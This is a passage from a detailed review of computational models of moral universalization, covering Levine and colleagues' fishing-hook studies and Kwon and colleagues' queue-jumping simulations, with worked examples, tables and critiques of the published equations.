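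Utility has no natural unit, and the prediction depends only on τ multiplied by the difference in utility. If we multiply every utility by ten and divide τ by ten, the prediction stays the same. But to use the same τ for two different problems, such as a ruined fishery and a blocked office toilet, we have to measure both on a common scale, which the equation doesn't provide.

### The fishery in numbers

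Suppose a fishery can sustain seven users of the new hook, and nobody is using it yet. Let U(n) be 0 for up to seven users and −1 for more than seven, with τ = 3 and β = −1. These values are invented for the example.

If three people are interested, U(0) − U(3) = 0, so the exponent is −1 and P = 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. If ten are interested, U(0) − U(10) = 1, so the exponent is 3 − 1 = 2 and P = 1 / (1 + 7.39), or about 0.12. Out of a hundred people who all judge this way, about 73 would approve in the first case and 12 in the second.

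The outcome-based model uses the same function but compares different points on the curve:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(τ(U(nₐ) − U(nₐ + 1)) + β))

Here nₐ is the number of people actually doing the act. Nobody is using the hook, so the model compares U(0) with U(1), which are equal. It gives 0.73 whether three people or ten are interested. It would classify the act as unacceptable only if seven people were already using the hook and an eighth wanted to start.

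The two models use the same curve, bias and τ, so the drop from 0.73 to 0.12 comes entirely from replacing "one more person" with "everyone who would like to". The effect of universalization is therefore much easier to isolate here than in the logical systems, where one had to check which premises each proof used.

### Three more rivals

Someone might get a similar answer without universalizing, by expecting the worst of other people. In what Levine and colleagues call the *pessimistic outcome* model, a person assumes that all the interested parties will use the hook and asks what one more user would change. The model replaces nₐ with nᵢ, so it compares U(nᵢ) with U(nᵢ + 1). With three interested parties, a fourth user does no harm. With seven, an eighth ruins the fishery, so the probability falls to 0.12. With ten, it rises back to 0.73, because the fishery would collapse even without an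 eleventh user. This is the clearest difference from universalization, under which using the hook is still wrong when far too many people want to.

The *rule-based* model ignores both the curve and the number of interested parties. The probability is some number p if no rule forbids the act, and 1 − p if one does.

The *norm-based* model looks at what fraction of the group thinks the act is wrong. The published formula is:

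P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(τ(nₚ/n) + θ))

Here nₚ is the number of people who hold the norm, n is the size of the group, and θ (theta) is a number between 0 and 1. Levine and colleagues describe θ as the fraction of the group that must hold the norm before a person is more likely than not to hold it too. The formula doesn't match that description, because if τ is positive, so is the exponent, and the probability of approval stays below one half even when nobody holds the norm. Writing the exponent as τ(nₚ/n − θ) fixes this, because the probability is then one half when nₚ/n equals θ.

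The norm-based model matters because people may assume that someone who wants the hook but leaves it alone thinks using it is wrong. If they do, nₚ is roughly nᵢ, and approval falls as interest rises. The table compares all five models for a group of 20 people, using the same invented values as before, with p = 0.8 and no rule against the hook. The norm-based row uses the corrected exponent, with its own τ of 10 and θ of 0.4.

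| Model | 3 interested | 7 interested | 8 interested | 10 interested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalization | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Outcome | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Pessimistic outcome | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Rule | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Norm | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

The norm-based model also predicts disapproval when ten people are interested. We can distinguish it from the universalization model by changing how many users the fishery can sustain instead of how many people are interested. If the fishery could sustain 15 users, the universalization model's output for ten interested people would return to 0.73, while the norm-based model's would stay at 0.27.

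### Counting the person who acts

The columns for seven and eight depend on whether nᵢ includes the person we are judging. By definition it should, since he would use the hook if he felt free to. But the pessimistic outcome model adds him as an extra user, so nᵢ has to exclude him in that model.

Levine and colleagues tell stories about a fisherman called John but leave him out of nᵢ, which is 0 when nobody else wants the hook. Taken literally, the universalization equation then compares U(0) with itself, even though John would use the hook. When they asked people to rate how well things would go, they included him, so a story with 19 other interested people went with a question about 20 users. In the invented fishery, adding John to the seven other interested people makes eight users, and the universalization model should give 0.12 instead of 0.73. The difference only matters near the threshold,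 but a programmer has to count the same way throughout.

### A reversed sign

Levine and colleagues also use an idealized curve, which they describe as 0 below the threshold and 1 at or above it. But U(n) is meant to measure how well things go, so these values rate a ruined fishery above a healthy one. With ten interested parties and the same τ and β as before, the exponent becomes 3 × (0 − 1) − 1 = −4, and the probability of approval rises to 0.98.

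This may be only an error in the description. They estimated τ from their data, and a negative τ would correct the direction of the predictions. They may also have meant 1 to stand for harm. They say the important feature of the idealized curve is that it is level on each side of the threshold, which is true of either version. Still, anyone who copies the published values and uses a positive τ will build a program that rates the hook as most acceptable when it would destroy the fishery.

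### Outside threshold problems

The equation can also be applied outside threshold problems, but it gives some odd results there. Suppose each piece of litter lowers utility by 0.1. With the same τ and β, the outcome-based model gives 0.67 for dropping one piece, while the universalization model gives 0.12 if ten people would like to litter. Both models count the litter against the act, but in the universalization model littering gets worse as more people want to do it. That model would also make armed robbery less wrong in a town with fewer would-be robbers, which is hard to believe.

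The model can err in the other direction on coordination problems. Suppose everyone in a country drives on the right but would prefer the left. If they all switched, the roads would be as safe as before, so U(nᵢ) = U(0). The model therefore gives 0.73 for driving on the left, even though one driver who switches alone will probably hit somebody.

Levine and colleagues' answer to both examples is that people have several ways of making moral judgments, and that "What if everyone did that?" is a poor explanation of why robbery or driving on the wrong side is wrong. But the equation doesn't include a rule for when a program should use it and when it should use something else, and Levine and colleagues leave open how people choose.

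### What the modeller supplies

The equation uses only two points on the curve, U(0) and U(nᵢ), but both values, and nᵢ itself, must come from outside it. In Levine and colleagues' work, the stories state how many people want the hook and how many the fishery can sustain. To get a more realistic curve, they asked a separate group to rate how much better or worse things would go with different numbers of users, on a scale from −50 to 50. A simulator could supply the curve instead. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) suggests that universalizing is probably slow and deliberate, partly because it requires so much information about the particular situation.

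The modeller also has to choose how to describe the act. Levine and colleagues ask whether, when John uses the hook on 17 July, the rule is that everybody may use it, that everybody named John may, or that everybody may on 17 July. They leave this open and compare it to the problem of inferring a rule from a single example. The choice changes nᵢ. If ten people want the hook but only two want it on 17 July, restricting the rule to that date raises the probability of approval from 0.12 to 0.73. Olson's logic had the same weakness, since a user could tailor the purpose in a maxim.

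The model uses everyone's welfare as its criterion and does not test for contradiction. A Kantian could also object to the hook, because if all ten interested people used it, there would soon be no fish, and the hook would no longer get anyone a bigger catch. One could capture that objection by replacing U with John's chance of catching more fish, then comparing a world where he alone uses the hook with one where everyone who wants to use it does. The logistic function would work just as well. Levine and colleagues considered this version but chose everyone's welfare because it matched people's judgments better.

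Le Pargneux (2025), in *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, interprets universalization as working out what everyone could agree to. Awad and colleagues similarly suggest that if everyone could feel free to do something, they could presumably agree to allow it. The equation doesn't guarantee agreement, because U(n) is a total. Suppose ten fishermen would each gain 0.1 from the hook, while an eleventh, who doesn't want it, would lose 0.5. The total rises by 0.5, and with the same τ and β the model gives a 0.92 probability of approval, even though the eleventh fisherman has a reason to refuse. A model of agreement would have to track each person's gains and losses separately. Levine and colleagues say their experiments can't determine whether people add up welfare or imagine a bargain.

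## Do people judge as the cognitive model predicts?

Levine and colleagues published their equation in 2020, along with five studies testing it. For the first four, they recruited adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people are paid small sums for short tasks. The fifth was mainly about children. The equation's most important prediction is that people will be less willing to let one man use a fishing hook when many others would like to use it, even if none of the others ever will use it.

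### Which explanations people accept

In Study 1, 130 participants judged explanations of why an act was wrong, rather than the act itself. They read 12 short stories in which somebody harmed someone, was unfair, helped a few people when they could have helped many, or contributed to a threshold problem, for example by taking more fish than is sustainable. For each story, participants saw four reasons why the act was wrong and said whether each was convincing. Each reason matched one of the four types of wrong, and the reason for threshold problems was "because if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad". Participants could accept any number of the reasons, including all or none.

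| Type of story | Accepted "if everyone did that" | Accepted the reason written for that type |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold problem | 77% | 77% |
| Harm | 52% | 90% |
| Unfairness | 29% | 87% |
| Helping too few people | 33% | 74% |

In the threshold problems, only 20% of responses accepted harm as the reason, 32% accepted unfairness, and 9% accepted that the person could have helped more people. Levine and colleagues ran the study again and got a similar pattern.

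The 52% for harm is a reason to interpret these answers cautiously. Hardly anyone needs to imagine universal punching to see that punching someone is wrong, but the outcome would be bad if everyone did it, and some participants may have called that reason convincing because it was true. They also chose from a list, and the question presupposed that the act was wrong. People who recognize a good explanation may still have reached their own verdict in some other way, so the later studies asked for verdicts.

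### John and the hook

Study 2a describes 20 people on holiday in a small lakeside town, where they fish sustainably. A powerful new hook becomes available. If fewer than three people use it, nothing bad happens, but if more than seven do, the fish will certainly be gone by the end of the summer. John, one of the holidaymakers, wants to use the hook and asks each of the others what they think.

In the low-interest version, none of the other 19 wants the hook, because they have enough fish and enjoy a leisurely pace. In the high-interest version, all 19 want it, but each has decided against it out of concern for the fish. In both versions, John knows that nobody else will use the hook, and the town has no rule against using it.

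When interest was low, 76% of participants found it acceptable for John to use the hook, compared with 44% when interest was high. These figures combine the fishing story with four others of the same structure, about gathering mushrooms, hunting birds, trapping rabbits and digging for clams.

The outcome-based and pessimistic outcome models each predict the same answer for both versions, because John's hook makes no difference to the fish whether 0 or 19 other people use one.

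The norm-based model could explain the drop if participants took the restraint of the other 19 as a sign of disapproval. Study 2b kept the other fishermen the same and changed the lake. In both versions, these fishermen would like to use the hook but are committed to traditional methods. In one, the fish population collapses if more than five people use the hook, though the fishermen don't know this. In the other, any number of people can use it harmlessly. Because the fishermen hold back for the same reason in both, a norm-based model predicts no difference in approval. Among the 250 participants, however, 51% approved of John's using the hook when there was a threshold, and 93% when there was none. Levine and colleagues got the same result when the fishermen knew about the threshold, and when the fishermen simply said that using the hook was wrong.

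The rival models leave out the plausible complaint that John is free-riding. In the high-interest version of Study 2a, he enjoys a healthy lake only because 19 other people are giving something up. When interest is low, they give up nothing, and without a threshold the lake would be healthy anyway. Someone who objects to free-riding would therefore give the predicted answers in both studies. Levine and colleagues asked a separate group why John's act was wrong in the high-interest story, and 86% accepted the explanation about everyone doing it. But 56% also accepted unfairness as an explanation, compared with 32% for the threshold problems in Study 1.

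### The tour boat

If everyone used the hook, that would hurt everyone on the lake and also defeat John's own purpose. Study 3 separated these two effects with a new scenario, in which John runs a motorized tour boat and can raise his profits with a new motor oil. The oil can also raise the fishermen's profits, but it destroys the fish if too many people use it. John doesn't sell fish, so he makes the extra money no matter how many others use the oil.

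Levine and colleagues randomly assigned people to judge either the hook or the oil, with high or low interest. After exclusions, 556 judgments remained. Approval of using the oil fell from 71% with low interest to 42% with high interest. This drop did not differ detectably from the drop for the hook (P = 0.59 for the interaction).

To check that people understood the stories as intended, the researchers asked a separate group what would happen if only John acted or if everyone did. The table gives the percentage who thought things would be no worse than before.

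| No worse than before | Only John acts | Everyone acts |
|---|---|---|
| Hook: the fishermen's welfare | 80% | 30% |
| Hook: John's welfare | 94% | 48% |
| Hook: John's chance of achieving his goal | 97% | 62% |
| Oil: the fishermen's welfare | 87% | 14% |
| Oil: John's welfare | 96% | 88% |
| Oil: John's chance of achieving his goal | 96% | 90% |

In the tour-boat story, the figure for John's welfare fell by only 8 percentage points when everyone acts, and the figure for his goal fell by 6. Approval fell by 29 points, so few of those who objected to the oil can have done so because it would stop working for John. The figure for the fishermen fell by 73 points.

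This is a problem for using the practical reading of Kant, which Singh and Olson both adopted, to describe how people judge. John's oil still serves his purpose in the universalized world, so a program that applied the test correctly would permit it, but 58% of participants in the high-interest version did not permit it.

Strangely, the program would also give opposite verdicts if John and a fisherman both tested the maxim of using the oil to raise their profits. In the universalized world, John's profits are up and the fisherman has nothing to sell, so John may use the oil and the fisherman may not. A Kantian could avoid this by requiring that everyone, not just the person asking, be able to will the law. Le Pargneux attributes a view of this kind to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who combined Kant's test with the idea of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The fishermen could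 reasonably reject a law that destroys their living, so this version gives the same verdict as the majority.

A Kantian could also look for a contradiction in the will. John might have a purpose that every rational agent shares and that ruining his neighbours would defeat. Levine and colleagues asked only about John's welfare and his goal in using the oil, so their results don't rule out such a contradiction. Kant also wasn't trying to predict what most people would say, so a survey would not have troubled him.

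The tour boat case also weakens the free-riding explanation. John doesn't benefit from the fishermen's restraint, because it makes no difference to him whether the lake has fish, yet approval still drops. The objection that he takes a liberty the fishermen deny themselves may itself be a form of universalization, which Awad and colleagues describe as a way of asking whether someone is claiming a privilege that they couldn't grant to everyone.

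The study doesn't show how people weigh one person's interests against another's. The oil benefits one man and harms all the fishermen, so people would judge against it whether they added up welfare, sided with the majority or protected whoever is worst off.

### Most people never changed their answer

Study 4 varied both the number of interested people and the number of hook users the lake could sustain. In one version, up to 4 people could use the hook harmlessly, and 7 would wipe out the fish. In the other, up to 10 could use it harmlessly, and 13 would wipe out the fish. Each of the 350 participants saw one version six times, in random order, with 0, 2, 7, 8, 13 and 19 other people interested.

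Of these participants, 55% approved of John's act all six times, and 18% disapproved all six times. The answers of the remaining 27%, about 95 people, varied. In this group, approval fell most steeply at the threshold, wherever the story had put it. Levine and colleagues selected these people because their answers varied, so some variation was guaranteed, but the selection did not guarantee that the drop would move with the threshold. That movement is the paper's best evidence that some people combine the two numbers as the equation does.

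The same result means that the equation alone predicts public opinion poorly. If P is the equation's output, approval in the whole sample should be about 0.55 + 0.27P. With the invented fishery values used earlier, P falls from 0.73 to 0.12 when the number of interested people rises from three to ten. Approval would fall only from 75% to 58%, and a program that followed the majority would always permit the hook.

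Levine and colleagues fitted τ and β only to the 27%, using the same two values for both versions of the lake. They compared the idealized curve with the one measured from a separate group's ratings, using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is lower when a model fits better and includes a penalty for each fitted parameter. The AIC was 609 with the measured curve and 621 with the idealized one. Both models have two parameters, so the difference of 12 comes entirely from fit and means the data are about 400 times as likely under the measured curve.

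Measuring the utilities only slightly improves the prediction of any one judgment. If the fit treated the six answers from each of 95 people as 570 separate judgments, an AIC of 609 means that the model with measured utilities gave an average probability of about 59% to the answer a person chose, compared with about 58% for the idealized curve and 50% for guessing. (The model averages are geometric means, worked out from the published AICs.) No single curve can do very well when people disagree. The AIC comparison also covers only two versions of universalization and none of the rival models.

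Adding the location of the threshold improved a statistical model of participants' moral judgments (P = 0.013), which a norm-based account wouldn't predict. The researchers also asked participants whether any rule prohibited the hook, and the answers did not help predict those judgments (P = 0.97).

The 18% of people who always disapproved may have been thinking about actual outcomes, since a similar share (14.6%) of the group that rated the utilities thought that even one person using the hook would make things worse. The 55% who always approved could also have been judging by outcomes, or by the absence of a rule, and their answers are consistent with either explanation.

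The share of participants who universalize depends on the study's design. From the difference between conditions, Levine and colleagues estimate that about 32% universalized in Study 2a and about 35% in Study 2b, although the difference between 93% and 51% is 42 points. Each participant in those studies saw one version, whereas participants in Study 4 answered the same question six times with different numbers. Repeating the question may hide some universalizers if people want to seem consistent, or it may lead more people to universalize by suggesting that the number should matter. When interest was high, 44% approved in Study 2a, fewer than the 55% who approved every time in Study 4, so the shares from one study don't carry over to another.

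### Children and the stone path

Study 5 presented simpler stories to children aged 4 to 11, recruited around Boston. In one, a boy called Jimmy wants to take a rock from a path for his collection. In the low-interest version, he is the only one who wants a rock. In the high-interest version, all the other children collect rocks too, but they have decided not to take any because they want to keep the path intact. Jimmy is alone when he acts, and no other child is going to take a rock.

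Each child heard one low-interest and one high-interest story. Of the 180 who answered both, 143 (79.4%) gave the same answer twice, with 74 saying "not okay" and 69 saying "okay". Only 26 children (14.4%) changed their answer in the predicted direction, while 11 (6.1%) changed in the opposite direction. That imbalance would be unlikely by chance (P = 0.02), but the net shift was about 8 children in 100.

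Because so few children switched, Levine and colleagues based their main analysis on the first story each child heard. The 185 children judged the act more acceptable when interest was low than when it was high (P = 0.009). The data were 5.58 times as likely if interest mattered as if it didn't (the Bayes factor). The effect was about 60% as large as in Study 2a, and the researchers found no sign that it changed with age. They also gave the stories to 201 adults, who showed the same pattern as in Study 2a.

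MIT News' *How we make moral decisions* reported that most of the children called it wrong to take a rock if everyone wanted one and permissible if only one child did. That could be true of the two groups' first answers, but readers can easily misread it as a claim about individual children, most of whom kept to their first answer.

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg argued that people learn to universalize only as adults, usually after training in philosophy. He classified people by the reasons they gave for their judgments. The children in Study 5 couldn't explain theirs, so he would not have classified them as universalizing. Levine takes this to mean that children universalize without being able to describe how they do it.

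The children's judgments have simpler possible explanations. In the high-interest story, Jimmy takes a piece of a path that the other children care about, and a child could object to that without imagining the path with no rocks left. A child could also infer a norm from everyone else's restraint. Study 2b ruled out that explanation for adults by using a version with no threshold, but Study 5 had no such version. Levine and colleagues advise caution about the results from children because they tested fewer of the model's predictions and made fewer checks. If universalizing takes as much effort and information as Awad and colleagues suggest, it is surprising that 4-year-olds would do it as well as 11-year-olds, unless the story gave them most of what they needed.

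### Who dropped out

Levine and colleagues excluded many participants, mainly for failing questions about the story.

| Study | Recruited | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 20 (13%) |
| 2a | 1,000 | 394 (39%) |
| 2b | 431 | 181 (42%) |
| 3, moral judgments | 840 | 284 (34%) |
| 3, ratings of outcomes | 402 | 16 (4%) |
| 4, moral judgments | 700 | 350 (50%) |
| 4, ratings of outcomes | 300 | 18 (6%) |
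| 5, children | 219 | 28 (13%) |

Using the control questions to remove participants who didn't accept that John would be the only user makes it more likely that those who remained were considering a purely hypothetical world. A participant who suspects that other fishermen will copy John has an ordinary outcome-based reason to object, and her objection is stronger when 19 of them want the hook. *Universalization and the Origins of Fiscal Capacity* (2025), a paper in economics, connects universalization to two biases of this kind: the false consensus effect, in which people project their own behaviour onto others, and magical thinking, in which they act as if their own choice could cause everyone else's.

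But the researchers excluded people based on answers they gave after being randomly assigned to conditions. If more people failed the questions in the high-interest version, where the premise that nobody follows John is harder to believe, the remaining groups may have differed in more than the story they read. The exclusions also affect the percentages. The 95 people whose answers varied in Study 4 are 27% of those who passed, but about one in seven of those recruited. Some of the excluded half may also have universalized, and there is no way to tell how many.

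Levine and colleagues preregistered Studies 2a, 2b and 4, putting their plans on record beforehand, and made the data public.

### Other countries, other methods

As of October 2026, no independent team appears to have published a direct replication of the five studies. Le Pargneux's 2025 review of the evidence for universalization in moral judgment describes only this paper and the work of Awad and colleagues on cutting in line, and Levine is an author of both. Le Pargneux says research on agreement-based moral thinking as a whole is still at an early stage, and he lists cultural variation among the open questions.

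The preprint *How universal is universalization?* notes that earlier evidence on rule-breaking came only from English-speaking residents of the United States. It used a video game that didn't depend on language to study when people think it acceptable to break a rule, with 2,652 participants in 20 countries, or about 130 per country on average. Universalization played an important role in every country, though its strength varied. This evidence is much broader than five studies of Americans, but it concerns breaking an existing rule. The fishing stories have no rule to break, and whether people in other countries would judge John's hook as Americans do is still untested.

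Economists have studied what people do rather than what they approve of. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) describes a 2024 study by van Leeuwen and Alger, who estimated a model that combines universalization with social preferences, such as caring about other people's payoffs. The combined model explained behaviour better than a model with only one of the two. However, economists usually define universalization differently. In the standard model, which Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull introduced in 2013, a person gives some weight to what *she* would earn if everyone acted as she does. This is equivalent to considering everyone's welfare when all the players are in the same position. The two differ in the case of John's lake, and the tour-boat results support using everyone's welfare.

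Other writers sometimes cite the 2020 paper for more than it claims. *Universalization and the Origins of Fiscal Capacity* calls universalization "a robust feature of human moral judgment" and uses it to support a model in which citizens universalize to some degree. Levine and colleagues say explicitly that they don't consider it the only or dominant mechanism of moral judgment, and in Study 4 nearly three quarters of the participants showed no sign of it.

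### When people universalize

The five studies don't explain why someone universalizes in one case and not in another. Levine and several colleagues later proposed a broader theory, *resource-rational contractualism*, in which people try to approximate what everyone would agree to but use rules and other shortcuts where possible to save effort. Le Pargneux describes a test of this theory by Trujillo and colleagues, in which participants judged whether someone may accept money to alter a neighbour's property without asking. About a third of the participants switched between following a rule and imagining a bargain, a third always imagined a bargain, and a third always followed the rule. The study concerned bargaining, not universalization, but it also found both stable differences between people and switching within one person.

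*The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026), a commentary in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, objects that computational capacity alone doesn't determine which moral process people use. It cites people's preferences among kinds of judgment and the lasting influence of "model-free" decisions, which rely on learned habits instead of predicted consequences. If this is right, more time to think would not necessarily have led the 55% in Study 4 to universalize. The objection is to the broader theory, which the results of the five studies don't depend on.

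People's judgments may also depend on how much information they have. The fishing stories gave participants all the numbers, so the studies test how people judge a forecast they are given, not whether they can make one. Real fishermen would have to estimate the numbers, and a disagreement about the fish could easily look like a disagreement about morality. Levine told MIT News that many problems of this kind never call for universalizing because the law has already dealt with them, as it has with fare-dodging on buses. People could universalize about climate change but often don't seem to, and she suggested that they may not know enough about the harm that would result.

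## Can a model simulate the universalized world instead of being told about it?

Two studies examined how people judge queue-jumping without the kind of numbers the fishing stories gave them, and the second replaced the supplied curve with a simulation.

In *Flexibility in Moral Cognition*, Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine (2022) showed people clips from a video game in which eight characters fetch water. The characters start in a line, and one leaves it and heads straight for the water. In some maps, the only source is a well that only one character can use at a time, so the line keeps things fair. In others, everyone could get water at once from a long stream, so the line just makes them wait.

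When only one character left the line, participants found it acceptable in 89% of trials where no line was needed and 28% of trials where a line was needed. No participant objected every time, so people weren't simply applying the rule "no cutting". The actual delay caused by leaving the line didn't explain the difference either.

People might still have objected because one person jumping the queue often leads others to do the same. In a second experiment, Kwon and colleagues told participants that all the other players had locked in their choices before the game began. They also kept the total time the same in every clip. At the stream, 72% of participants still found leaving the line acceptable, compared with only 20% at the well.

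A third experiment used 13 maps, including six where it was unclear whether anyone needed a line, and each clip stopped soon after the character left the line. One group judged whether the act was acceptable, and another judged how much better or worse off everyone would be if they all felt free to leave the line. The two groups' average judgments were closely correlated (r = 0.84).

One result from the first experiment doesn't fit a pure universalization model. In the maps that needed a line, approval rose from 28% with one line-leaver to 57% with three or four, and to 72% when all eight left. The world in which everyone feels free to leave is the same in all three clips, so a model that evaluates only that world would predict the same approval each time. Kwon and colleagues suggest that breaking a norm may seem less serious when fewer people follow it. They also point out that nobody can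 stand in line if there is no line left.

### Simulating a world without the line

*When it is not out of line to get out of line* (Kwon, Tan and colleagues, 2023) used the same kind of game to compute what would happen if everyone felt free to leave the line. The researchers made 39 maps that differed in the number of entrances to the water, the amount of room inside, and the number and location of water sources. For each map, 49 people watched a clip of one agent leaving the line and rated the act from −50 (completely unacceptable) to 50 (completely acceptable). Another 50 watched the same clips and rated how much better or worse off everyone would be if they all felt at liberty to leave.

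The simulation works like this:

1. Each agent has a goal, which is first to reach water and then to carry it to the storage buckets. Filling a bucket takes three time steps.
2. The agent finds the shortest route to its goal, treating the other agents as obstacles that won't move.
3. It chooses its next move with a slightly random rule that favours short routes.
4. The agents move one after another, in the order in which they originally stood in line. No two can occupy the same square.
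5. Everyone plans again from the new positions, until all eight have delivered their water.

Kwon and colleagues ran this five times for each map and averaged the results. The rule in step 3 is:

πᵢ(a | s) = exp(−Cᵢ(s, a)/T) / Σ exp(−Cᵢ(s, a′)/T)

Here πᵢ(a | s) is the probability that agent i makes move a in situation s, and Cᵢ(s, a) is the length of the shortest route that begins with that move. The sum runs over all the moves the agent could make. T is the temperature, and a higher value makes the choice more random.

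Suppose an agent has two moves, and one leads to a route that is a step longer. At temperature T = 1, it takes the longer route 27% of the time. Kwon and colleagues used T = 0.0001, which makes the longer route exp(−10,000) times as likely as the shorter one, so the agent practically never takes it. The randomness then does little more than break ties between equally short routes, but this is still useful because agents with no randomness sometimes got stuck. Kwon and colleagues chose this temperature because the agents finished quickly with it, not because it made the model agree with people's moral judgments.

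Singh had to enter the convention of trust as a premise, whereas the jam at the entrance when everyone rushes for the water follows from the map, the rules of movement and the way the agents plan. The modeller supplies all three, but the same few assumptions work for 39 different maps, some of which produce no jam.

The simulation also assumes that all eight agents are interested parties. Kwon and colleagues describe a model in which people would leave the line if they could reasonably expect to benefit, but the simulated agents never compare leaving with staying. They all head for the water, although in a narrow corridor the shortest route may be the line itself.

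### Four ways to score a world

Kwon and colleagues score each world by comparing it with one where everybody stays in line. They use four measures:

- *Welfare* (ΔW) is the total time that the eight agents save. It is negative if they lose time overall.
- *Ordinal harm* (OH) is the number of places that agents lose in the finishing order, added up over everyone who loses any. It only compares agents who use the same water source, so going off to a different well pushes nobody back.
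- *Cardinal harm* (CH) is the total extra time for the agents who finish later than they would have in line.
- *Inequality* (ΔI) is the change in the gap between the first and last finishing times.

They divide all of these except ordinal harm by the time the last agent would need if everyone stayed in line, so that easy and difficult maps are comparable.

For example, suppose four people in a line would finish after 10, 14, 18 and 22 steps. The last person cuts to the front, and each of the others finishes four steps later. The finishing times are still 10, 14, 18 and 22, so total welfare and inequality don't change. But three people have each lost a place, so ordinal harm is 3, and cardinal harm is 12/22, or about 0.55.

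The same measures can score either the actual outcome, where one agent leaves the line, or the simulated world where everyone feels free to. In the second case, the score is the act's *universalizability*:

Univ(M) = the average of M over the simulated runs

The modeller can choose any measure for M, so the evaluation criterion is separate from the forecast and can be changed without running a new simulation.

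### What predicted people's judgments

Kwon and colleagues fitted a linear regression to the average moral judgment of each map. With welfare as the criterion for universalizability, the result was:

judgment = 4.33 + 4.12 Univ + 41.99 ΔW − 4.22 OH + 32.68 CH + 67.48 ΔI

The model's predictions correlated with people's judgments at r = 0.89. Kwon and colleagues removed the measures one at a time to see what each contributed, and compared the models by AIC, where lower is better.

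| Model | AIC | Correlation with judgments |
|---|---|---|
| All five measures | 314.3 | 0.89 |
| Without universalizability | 326.2 | 0.84 |
| Without welfare | 322.7 | 0.85 |
| Without ordinal harm | 328.1 | 0.83 |
| Without cardinal harm | 316.5 | 0.88 |
| Without inequality | 318.0 | 0.87 |

Universalizability clearly improves the predictions, but ordinal harm improves them slightly more. On its own, actual welfare predicts people's judgments better (r = 0.73) than universalizability does (r = 0.65). Most of what people responded to was therefore visible in the clip.

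Welfare and cardinal harm both count the delays that a queue-jumper causes, so the plus sign in front of cardinal harm doesn't mean that people like those delays. Welfare equals the time saved by those who gain minus the time lost by those who are held up. If we combine the two terms, each unit of time saved adds 42 points and each unit of time lost subtracts about 9. When Kwon and colleagues left welfare out of the regression, the coefficient of cardinal harm became negative, as one would expect. They mention rescaling both harm measures to run from −50 to 0, but the published coefficients are far too large for that scale and fit the original definitions. They also write that all five measures were significant, although their table doesn't mark cardinal harm as significant.

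The coefficient on inequality is harder to explain because it implies that people prefer cuts that widen the gap between first and last. One possible reason is that the gap also widens when the first person finishes sooner and nobody finishes later. By itself, inequality correlated only weakly with people's judgments (r = 0.17).

Welfare and cardinal harm worked about equally well as criteria for judging the universalized world, with AICs of 314.3 and 315.8, too close to tell them apart. Inequality and ordinal harm gave AICs of about 325, hardly better than leaving universalization out. If a rush for the water slows nearly everyone down, welfare and cardinal harm are almost the same measure. Finding out which one people care about would take different maps, such as one where a free-for-all saves time overall but always leaves the same person waiting.

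Kwon and colleagues also fitted the regression to each participant separately. Universalizability was a significant predictor for 64% of them, ordinal harm for 59% and welfare for 51%. The 64% is far above the 27% whose answers varied in the fishing study, yet Kwon and colleagues still describe the people who universalize as a substantial minority. These percentages are rough because each regression estimates five overlapping effects from 39 answers.

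### A cut that saves time

In one map, a narrow path leads to a single well. The agents enter in pairs, fill their buckets together and come back out. One agent leaves the line, goes to the front and enters the path after a pair has entered. This saves time overall, makes the finishing times more equal and delays the others only a little, but people judged it wrong. Kwon and colleagues attribute the judgment largely to universalization, since things would go badly if everyone headed straight for the well.

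Invented finishing times can show how the regression handles a case like this. Suppose the pairs would finish after 20, 40, 60 and 80 steps if everyone stayed in line. The last agent cuts in behind the first pair and finishes after 25 steps. The first three pairs each finish 2 steps late, and the seventh agent, now alone on the path, finishes after 78. In total, the eight agents need 355 steps instead of 400. Suppose also that they would need 720 if they all rushed for the well.

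| Measure | Value | Points added to the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Universalizability | −4 | −16.5 |
| Welfare | 0.5625 | +23.6 |
| Ordinal harm | 5 | −21.1 |
| Cardinal harm | 0.15 | +4.9 |
| Inequality | −0.05 | −3.4 |

With the constant of 4.33, the predicted judgment is about −8, or mild disapproval. If a free-for-all were no worse than the line, universalizability would be 0 and the prediction would be about +8, so the universalization step changes the verdict. Ordinal harm changes it too, since the prediction would be about +13 if the cut moved nobody back a place.

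This matters for the real map because Kwon and colleagues' graph of it omits ordinal harm. The agent who cut in presumably pushed several others back a place, even if the delay was short, and people may have objected to that as much as to the imagined jam.

In another map, the two kinds of reasoning conflict in the opposite way. If everyone left the line, some agents would get in each other's way, but they would have enough room to sort it out. The one agent who actually leaves, however, happens to slow many of the others down, and people's judgments reflected this.

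Three of the maps (numbered 5, 17 and 29) start from exactly the same positions and differ only in what happens next. The simulation begins from the starting positions, so all three should get the same universalizability score, apart from random variation between runs. The 39 maps are numbered by how morally acceptable people judged the act in each, from least to most, so the simulation can't explain any of the difference in how people judged these three.

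### Did people run a simulation?

People's forecasts of the free-for-all correlated with the simulation at r = 0.84. That is a good result for such a simple model, although people were asked how much better or worse off everyone would be, which is close to what the welfare score measures.

These results don't show that people simulate anything. A participant could notice one well behind a narrow entrance and conclude that a rush would end badly, without imagining anyone's path. Kwon and colleagues varied such features across the maps, but their reported regressions don't include them as a rival explanation. The researchers say only that the judgments are consistent with people using a simulation.

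People's forecasts also changed when the map stayed the same and only the result of the single cut was different. Participants seem to have used what they had just seen as a clue to what would happen if everyone did it. This makes it harder to separate universalization from reasoning about outcomes, because a bad outcome can make the act look less universalizable. The third experiment in 2022 partly avoided the problem by stopping the clips early.

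### The cost of imagining everybody

Working out exactly what eight people would do requires considering all of them together. If each can step in four directions or wait, there are 5⁸, or 390,625, combinations of moves at each time step, and about 8 × 10⁵⁵ over ten steps. The 2023 simulation avoids this by letting each agent plan separately, which takes at most 40 route searches per step, one for each possible move of each agent. A computer can do that easily, but it is far more than anyone could do in their head while watching a clip.

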